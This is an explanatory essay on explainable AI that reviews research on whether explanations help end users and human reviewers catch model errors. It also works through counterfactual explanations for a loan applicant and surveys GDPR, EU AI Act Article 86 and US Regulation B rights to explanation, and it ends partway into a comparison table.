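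In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. The increase was larger for correct answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, from 54% to 58%. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's description of reasoning traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". Only explanations that argued both for and against an answer clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

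### The provider's interest in being trusted

A provider that wants to win users' trust may prefer an explanation that makes its system look good to one that is useful. Engineers debugging their own model have less reason to prefer a flattering explanation, because any fault it hides will cause them trouble later.

Providers can mislead users without stating anything false, because one decision usually has several correct explanations. A higher income, less debt or more time in the job could each have been enough for the applicant who scored 33 to get a loan. A lender that expects criticism for penalising people who change jobs could mention only income. Martens and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked to borrow less. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that the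 model would also have approved her if she were a man.

The news interviews included an example of this conflict. A data scientist who opposed explanations for readers compared them with giving readers control over recommendations. The data scientist said that news sites had tried such controls and dropped them, partly because they made it harder for a site to promote stories it considered important.

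Providers can also have good reasons to hold information back. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a credit card company explains that it flagged a payment because the amount was a round number. Fraudsters then avoid round numbers. The company's engineers need this detail to improve the system, and honest customers may want it too, but publishing it would weaken those customers' protection against fraud.

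### Would simpler explanations be enough?

There is a case for giving end users simpler versions of the explanations engineers use. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 factors, does not understand them, and ignores a model that would have improved his decisions. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that making explanations understandable and relevant to end users' situations should take priority over strict technical accuracy. It cites education research in which slightly simplified explanations often taught people more than precise but incomprehensible ones.

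But an explanation can be simple and still fail. "55% of the decision was decided by your age" and "I will stand still" are both simple, but they leave out what the user would need to know. Shortening a list of 100 factors to the top five makes it easier to read, but an applicant still wouldn't learn from it that an extra $200 of income would have changed the decision, as in another of Martens and colleagues' examples.

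*User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024) shows how these questions vary. In the study, 39 people saw several explanations of a model that classified mushrooms as edible or not. The explanations included SHAP and LIME charts, counterfactuals, and short rules about a mushroom's features. Some participants were mushroom experts, and the others were students with or without technical training.

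Students without technical training found the explanations legible but hard to interpret. They liked the rules, which were the simplest format, but to understand the charts they asked for more information, such as legends, titles and descriptions of how each chart worked.

The experts objected instead that many of the features in the charts were useless for identifying a mushroom's species, which they do first because the species determines whether the mushroom is poisonous. Several stopped interpreting the charts and explained mushroom biology. The experts used the explanations mainly to criticise the dataset. Better data or an account of how the makers had chosen the features might have answered their criticism, but a simpler chart would not have.

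Some users also want technical detail and can use it. Martens and colleagues note that a simple story satisfies some people affected by a decision, while others need a rigorous technical justification. An accountant who disputes a loan refusal may want the whole formula so she can check the arithmetic. If the lender assumes every applicant wants only a one-sentence explanation, she loses the chance to find a mistake.

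Weber is more doubtful about explaining AI to end users. He argues that the inner workings of any software are opaque to them, so developers are the more natural audience for explanations of a model. That may be true of explanations of how a model works, but users can still want to know other things about a system. Nahar and colleagues report that end users rarely ask for technical explanations and care more about whether a model is involved, what data it uses and whether an independent party has audited it.

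The need for detail can change from one problem to the next. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who were familiar with a problem benefited most from the reasoning trace or its summary, while those who doubted they could solve it did best with arguments for and against. Ehsan and colleagues suggest giving users a plain-language reason that they can expand to see the numbers behind it. They did not test this design, and it calls for caution because people in both groups of their study were impressed by numbers they did not understand.

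## Do explanations help a human in the loop catch the AI's mistakes?

A loan officer who can overrule a credit score is a human in the loop. Organisations employ such reviewers mainly because AI systems make mistakes, and for some high-stakes uses the law requires human oversight. A reviewer who approves everything the system recommends adds expense without making anyone safer, so reviewers need to be able to tell good advice from bad. In experiments since 2018, however, explanations have often made people agree with the AI more, even when it was wrong.

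### Appropriate reliance

A reviewer relies on a system appropriately if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Measuring both requires the share of right advice she accepts, which should be high, and the share of wrong advice she accepts, which should be low.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 85% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she decides correctly whenever she rejects wrong advice.

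| | Without explanations | With explanations | Following the AI every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 68 | 76 | 80 |
| Right advice overturned | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 79 | 80 |

Explanations raise the officer's accuracy from 76% to 79%, and a study that measured only accuracy would count that as a success. But she now catches 3 errors instead of 8, so she has become a weaker safeguard. In general, if the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer accepts a share a of its right advice and a share b of its wrong advice, then:

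accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Both results are also below the 80% the lender would get by following the AI every time. To beat the AI, the officer has to catch more errors than the number of right answers she overturns. With explanations she overturns 4 right answers, so she would need to catch at least 5 of the 20 errors.

Mistakes are seldom equally bad, but accuracy weights them equally. In cancer screening, for example, accepting a false all-clear can lead to a death, while overturning a correct one may lead only to an unnecessary scan. With the numbers above, the reviewer without explanations does less harm overall if an uncaught error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as an overturned right answer.

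*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Reliance is outcome-graded when it is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right in each case, and strategy-graded when it is judged by whether following the AI was a sensible policy beforehand. An officer who follows a highly accurate system on a case she cannot assess herself has a good strategy, even if the recommendation turns out to be wrong.

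### Early experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the model's formula, whose simplest version used only two facts, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone.

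In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, though they would have been more accurate if they had. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

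The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. The fourth tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. A lender might therefore help its officers more by flagging unusual applications than by printing the loan formula beside each score.

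Other early studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of them and found none in which people with an AI's help outperformed the AI alone. In one, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, compared with 51% for people alone and 75% for people with the AI's help. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy.

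Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants earned money for each right answer, and those who judged reviews could earn a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by always following the AI.

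On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they scored 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve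 significantly.

The form of the explanation matters too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based only on features with explanations that included examples. Those with examples made people more likely to switch from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, but less likely to keep a right first answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

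### Making people think first

One response is to change when people see the advice. Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that interrupt quick judgments and make people think analytically. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

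Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. Some participants saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, some of them with a note about the AI's confidence. Others first had to click, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. The table shows how well the 199 participants in the analysis identified the ingredient.

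| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, because people also followed the AI less often when it was right. Even with forcing, people did much worse than those without AI on the cases the AI got wrong.

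When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose a screen by asking its loan officers which one they preferred could therefore pick the one that made them worst at catching errors. Forcing also helped more among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only when it is likely to improve the decision.

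### When do explanations help?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from getting it right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

Researchers tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes in solving mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one, which was right 80% of the time. In one experiment with 340 people, half also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

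The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Solving a maze that size alone takes much more effort than following a highlighted line. In another experiment, people who received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, even though both versions contained the same information.

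Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation, which would account for many of the disappointing experiments.

The loan officer can see that the refused applicant lost 15 points for a short time in the job, but no explanation can let her check whether the applicant would repay over the next five years. An explanation can help her check the inputs. If the screen shows that the formula used 1 year in the job, and an employer's letter in the application gives 11, she can spot the error in seconds and correct the score from 33 to 83.

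Guo and colleagues instead argue that an explanation helps by giving people information they would otherwise miss. They reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, on detecting deceptive text, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the other, on judging whether text was positive or negative, the explanations added little to what people had already noticed, which would explain why they hardly helped. Guo and colleagues recommend testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people missed.

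These accounts can conflict. A reader can't easily verify that a hotel review is fake, so Fok and Weld would expect an explanation to help little, whereas Guo and colleagues would expect it to help if it pointed to clues the reader had overlooked. The improvement in detecting deception seems to support Guo and colleagues. But in the studies of fake reviews that Bansal and colleagues examined, the AI was far more accurate than people, so part of any improvement could come from people agreeing with the AI more often.

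### What the meta-analyses found

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison. Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

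Two tasks from a single earlier study, which used the same AI accuracy and a similar screen for both, show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. This complicates human oversight, because organisations often adopt an AI because it is more accurate than their staff.

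Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Across the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35), so the problem persists with more capable AI.

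The new analysis revises the finding on explanations. Improvements over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. However, the experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory. The larger improvements also don't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes. The loan officer in the worked example improved with explanations because she agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

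In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some people received one combined recommendation from an AI that used several types of data, while others received separate advice based on each type. Adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. According to the paper, the improvement should not be taken as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

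The recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging because it shows that explanations can improve average decisions, but there is still little sign that they generally make people better at detecting errors. One reason for caution is that many of the experiments used paid online workers, who benefited less from AI than other participants in the 2026 analysis. Professionals with more at stake may use explanations better.

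### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposes evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering instead of recommending a decision and then justifying it. A loan officer might ask for the evidence for and against approving an applicant, and then make up her own mind. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions on a very large scale.

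One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a fact is if a hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

Suppose 10% of past borrowers who repaid were in their first year in a job, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The ratio is 0.5 and its base-2 logarithm, the weight, is −1, so being new in a job is evidence against the applicant repaying. Suppose also that 60% of those who repaid had low debts, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. The ratio is 2 and the weight is +1, so having low debts is equally strong evidence in favour.

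Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this approach experimentally in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw positive and negative evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected correct advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations. Palod and colleagues similarly found a benefit from showing arguments for and against an answer.

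A newer experiment found a change in the kind of mistakes people made but no gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Two other groups received a recommendation, one with an explanation and the other with a way to explore alternatives.

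Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can distinguish two kinds of case from how much evidence they need before answering "yes". The hit rate H is the share of real themes that a person finds, and the false alarm rate F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly report. The threshold for answering "yes" is:

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here Z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and a lower c means the person needs less evidence. Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 100 files that match a suspect and 100 that do not. The first finds 80 of the matches and reports 20 false ones, while the second finds 90 and reports 30 false ones. Both are right 160 times out of 200, but c is 0 for the first and about −0.38 for the second, who wrongly implicates ten more people.

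Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in the experiment. Compared with people who had no AI, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who received only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also received an explanation. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those with no AI, but they averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

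Whether a lower threshold is harmful depends on the task. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a shift towards "yes" was not obviously bad for this puzzle. It would matter more in forensic analysis, where each extra "yes" could be a false accusation. Benk and Miller report that people with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible, but their participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to professional investigators.

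Withholding recommendations may also help people learn. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which is about medical emergencies, cites a study in which people making nutrition decisions learned more from AI explanations without recommendations than with no AI. In an emergency, though, a doctor may have little time to weigh the evidence.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Field evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard practice or screening supported by AI.

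The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions in the images. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that these marks came with scores from 1 to 98, and that 16 radiologists read the examinations, all but two of them with more than five years' experience. The marks and scores showed the radiologists where to look and how suspicious the software rated the images, but did not explain why a region might be cancer.

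| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers (diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The difference in interval cancers could have been due to chance, but the result met the trial's main goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. In an interim analysis, radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower with AI support, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

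This trial is much stronger evidence of practical benefit than an experiment with word puzzles, but it isn't a test of explanations. It compared two whole procedures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the marks, the scores or the decision to give high-risk cases a second reader. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. The results fit the idea that help should be easy to verify, because a radiologist can look at a marked region and judge it. They also fit the finding in the 2026 meta-analysis that people and AI did better together when they divided the work.

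Radiologists still have to look for cancers that the software misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI on past mammograms. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist reads an examination without the top score. If that radiologist treated a low score as an all-clear, they could miss a cancer that nobody else would look for.

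*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another design, used in the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the first readings, but it doesn't save radiologists' time the way MASAI's single readings do.

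### What a reviewer needs besides information

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that the policies assume, without evidence, that people can do this effectively. When people cannot, the policies give governments false confidence in faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The loan officer who catches 3 errors out of 20 would satisfy a rule that requires human review, and the lender could still blame her for the 17 she missed.

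Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

More recent work mostly accepts the criticism but treats poor oversight as something organisations can fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, including harm that the reviewer causes by intervening. Meeting this standard requires designing the technology, the reviewer's role and the organisation together. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and theories of work design to argue that researchers have focused on reviewers' thinking and on technical features but neglected oversight as a job.

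*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives several conditions for human reviewers to catch an AI's mistakes. Reviewers should know that they are allowed to overrule the system, and overruling it should not damage their careers. They need training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. When they make a decision, they also need to see the system's confidence, the main factors behind its output and its limits.

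A lender can undermine all of this by setting a target for how many applications an officer finishes. Suppose the target is 60 in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. Agreeing with the score takes her one minute, but it takes twenty to check an employer's letter and write a justification for overruling the score, so she falls further behind each time she overrules one. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, she would check less even if the explanations were excellent, because the benefit to her wouldn't justify the effort of checking. The lender could give her more time for unusual applications or stop counting them towards the target.

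Training requires feedback, and reviewers in many jobs get little. A loan officer, for example, cannot easily find out when her judgment is better than the system's, because there is no repayment record for refused applicants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that helping people learn from experience could improve how they work with AI. It identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task.

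A lender could provide this feedback by mixing old applications with known outcomes into a loan officer's work, including some that the system scored wrongly. The lender could then tell her which errors she missed and calculate how often she accepts the system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. This test would also provide some of the evidence that Green wants before an organisation relies on human review. Officers would have to take it under their normal workload, because a reviewer who catches errors when she has twenty minutes per case may miss them when she has eight.

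## What explanation serves a person about whom an AI system has decided?

If the score and the loan officer are both wrong about a case, the applicant may be the only person left who could notice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes how an explanation could help someone in that position understand why the decision went against them, find grounds to contest it, or learn what to change to get a different result in future.

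For the applicant who scored 33 and needed 45, understanding the decision might mean learning that a short time in the job lowered the score the most. Changing the outcome means gaining another 12 points. Contesting it means showing that 33 is the wrong score, or that the lender should not score people this way. An explanation that helps with one of these goals may not help with the others.

### The smallest change that would have been enough

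Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people counterfactual explanations instead of an account of how the model works. A layperson could hardly reason about the inner workings of a modern model, and companies want to protect trade secrets and stop people gaming their systems. A counterfactual largely avoids these problems because it includes only facts about the person and the result.

The ideal counterfactual, in their definition, alters the facts as little as possible. For the loan, this is an optimisation problem:

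minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 45

Here x is the applicant's actual income, debt and years in the job, x′ is an altered version of x, f is the scoring formula, and d measures the distance between x and x′. Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, so d needs a common unit to compare them with years. One choice is each input's standard deviation, which measures how widely applicants differ on that input. Suppose it is 20 for income, 10 for debt and 4 for years in the job.

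| Single change | New value | Points gained | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by 20 | 60 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 20 / 20 = 1.0 |
| Debt down by 15 | 5 | 0.8 × 15 = 12 | 15 / 10 = 1.5 |
| 2.4 more years in the job | 3.4 | 5 × 2.4 = 12 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 |

The nearest change is the extra 2.4 years in the job. If d adds up the distances, no mixture of changes is nearer, because one standard deviation of time in the job is worth 20 points, compared with 12 for income and 8 for debt.

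That answer doesn't help someone who needs the loan now. The calculation compares each change with the differences between applicants, but it doesn't account for how hard the change would be for this applicant.

### Advice that a person can follow

A change is actionable if the person could really make it. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and suggest considering the person's capabilities and how far each fact can change. In the optimisation problem, this means searching only values of x′ that the applicant could reach.

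Suppose the applicant needs the money within three months. Three more months in their job would add only 1.25 points, leaving them 10.75 short. To make up the rest, they would have to raise their income by 17.9 thousand or cut their debt by 13.4 thousand, which is two-thirds of what they owe. They may have no way to qualify in time, and the lender can tell them this only if it has asked about their circumstances.

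Offering several counterfactuals makes it less important to guess which one will suit the person. Wachter and colleagues recommend a varied set, which could include changes to more than one fact. Here, 5 thousand more income, 5 thousand less debt and one more year in the job would add 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 points. Their combined distance is 1.0, so the software would rank this combination below waiting 2.4 years, but many people would find it easier and it could take only one year.

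A varied set of counterfactuals also reveals more about the lender's formula. Anyone who sees the three single changes can work out that the lender treats 20 thousand of income, 15 thousand of debt and 2.4 years in a job as equivalent, and can then infer the formula's relative weights. Counterfactuals protect trade secrets less well for a simple model than for a complex one.

Changing one fact can also change others. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as holding every other variable constant, but an applicant who moves to a job paying 60 thousand starts again at zero years in the job. Their score would be 20 + 36 − 16 + 0 = 40, which is still too low, and the new job would have to pay about 68.4 thousand for them to be approved. Side effects can also help an applicant. Someone who stays in the same job and pays off 2 thousand of debt a year gains 6.6 points a year, and would be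 approved after about 1.8 years instead of 2.4.

To allow for this, the lender needs to know how the facts influence one another, and the scoring formula does not contain that information. Wachter and colleagues designed their method to work without knowledge of causes, though they suggest calculating changes in income and career together so that the result is realistic.

Advice can also go out of date. Wachter and colleagues aim to help people change the outcome only under the current model. Suppose the applicant waits 2.4 years, as the lender advised, but meanwhile the lender retrains the model on newer loans and the weight on each year in the job falls from 5 to 4. The applicant now scores 20 + 24 − 16 + 13.6 = 41.6, so the lender refuses them again.

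The lender could build in a margin by advising people how to reach 50 instead of 45. This applicant would then need 17 more points, which means 3.4 more years in the job or 28.3 thousand more in income. Paying off the whole debt would earn only 16 points, so it would no longer be enough by itself. The margin makes the advice safer, but everyone has to do more, including people who would have passed without it. Alternatively, the lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. This is realistic when someone can pay off a debt in three months, but much less so when they must wait more than two years.

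### Contesting an error or a rule

Now suppose the applicant owes 2 thousand, but somebody typed 20. The correct score is 20 + 24 − 1.6 + 5 = 47.4, and the applicant should have got the loan. "You would have qualified with 2.4 more years in the job" still accurately describes how the formula treated the application, but an applicant who acted on it would wait years for a loan they already qualified for.

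If a lender rejects an applicant after wrongly recording a debt of 20, "You would have qualified with a debt of 5 instead of 20" is a more useful explanation than "You would have qualified with a debt of 5", because the applicant can see that the 20 is wrong. The standard form that Wachter and colleagues propose includes the values the system used, so a person can spot errors, but only in the facts it mentions. To check for mistakes properly, a person needs all the figures the system used and their sources.

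Advice is no more help to someone who objects to the rule itself, like the mortgage applicant in the redlined neighbourhood. An applicant who is new in a job because they spent two years caring for a parent may think it unfair that the lender counts time in the job at all. They would need evidence of whether the rule predicts repayment for people like them, and someone at the lender who has to defend the rule.

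McDermid and colleagues explain why software cannot itself justify a decision. A model gives an input a large weight because doing so made it more accurate in training, so any justification has to refer to choices people made during development.

Some counterfactuals do provide grounds for a complaint. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes what someone's belief depends on, whether or not the belief is sensible, and give the example of a person who trusts Capricorns. A lender whose model favoured Capricorns could truthfully tell an applicant that a birthday in early January would have secured the loan. The applicant couldn't act on this information but could use it as strong evidence in a complaint. Software that suggests only changes people can make gives better advice, but it would leave out birthdays, age, sex and other fixed traits, and so can remove the information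 that would help someone show discrimination.

### The €10 phone contract

One woman's attempt to get an explanation has shaped EU law. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused the woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In most cases where it allows such decisions, people can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

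Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency objected that its method was a trade secret, but in October 2019 a federal court found that it had not provided enough information. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, although the phone operator had acted on the opposite assessment. The city of Vienna still declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that the agency had already done enough.

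CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

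In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, but in February 2025 the CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

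In its judgment, the CJEU comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It says the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the reasons above, such an explanation might not help her detect an error, but a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their data and check that it is correct. An applicant who wants to contest a decision should ask for both the explanation and the data.

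The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. An independent body can therefore examine what the explanation is based on, although the person affected may never see the formula.

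### When a human makes the final decision

Article 22 can apply to a credit score even when a bank's loan officers make the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which established that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

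Article 86 of the AI Act is also meant to cover decisions in which a person examines the case and the score is one influence among several. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* states that the right applies to most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, when a deployer bases a decision on their output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

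In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) list systems for credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, public benefits and health insurance pricing among those Article 86 covers. They acknowledge that SCHUFA removed much of the need for a separate right. But they argue that lawmakers must have intended Article 86 to add something, so it should apply to any use of a system that could materially influence the decision. On this reading, a loan applicant could ask about the credit score even if a loan officer had considered the case carefully.

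For now, the right has little practical effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. In *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, European Commission officials explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect in the meantime because no system would yet count as high-risk.

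Even after that date, the Act will apply to the operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged may therefore owe its applicants no explanation under Article 86. Applicants could still use the GDPR where it applies, but the Commission has proposed amending that law as well. In its summary *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on the rest of the reform package in the first half of 2027.

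### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent, but lenders there have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an adverse-action notice to state the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot meet this requirement by citing its internal standards or by telling applicants only that they missed a qualifying score, for example that they scored 33 and needed 45.

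Lenders usually give up to four reasons, often from a standard list of codes. If this lender ranked the reasons by how far the applicant fell below the average, the notice would list a short time in the job first, then income and debt. That would help the applicant understand the decision, but it would not show that 2.4 more years in the job would have been enough. An applicant who does owe money might also read "too much debt" without suspecting a typing error.

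| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | EU AI Act, Article 86 | US Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
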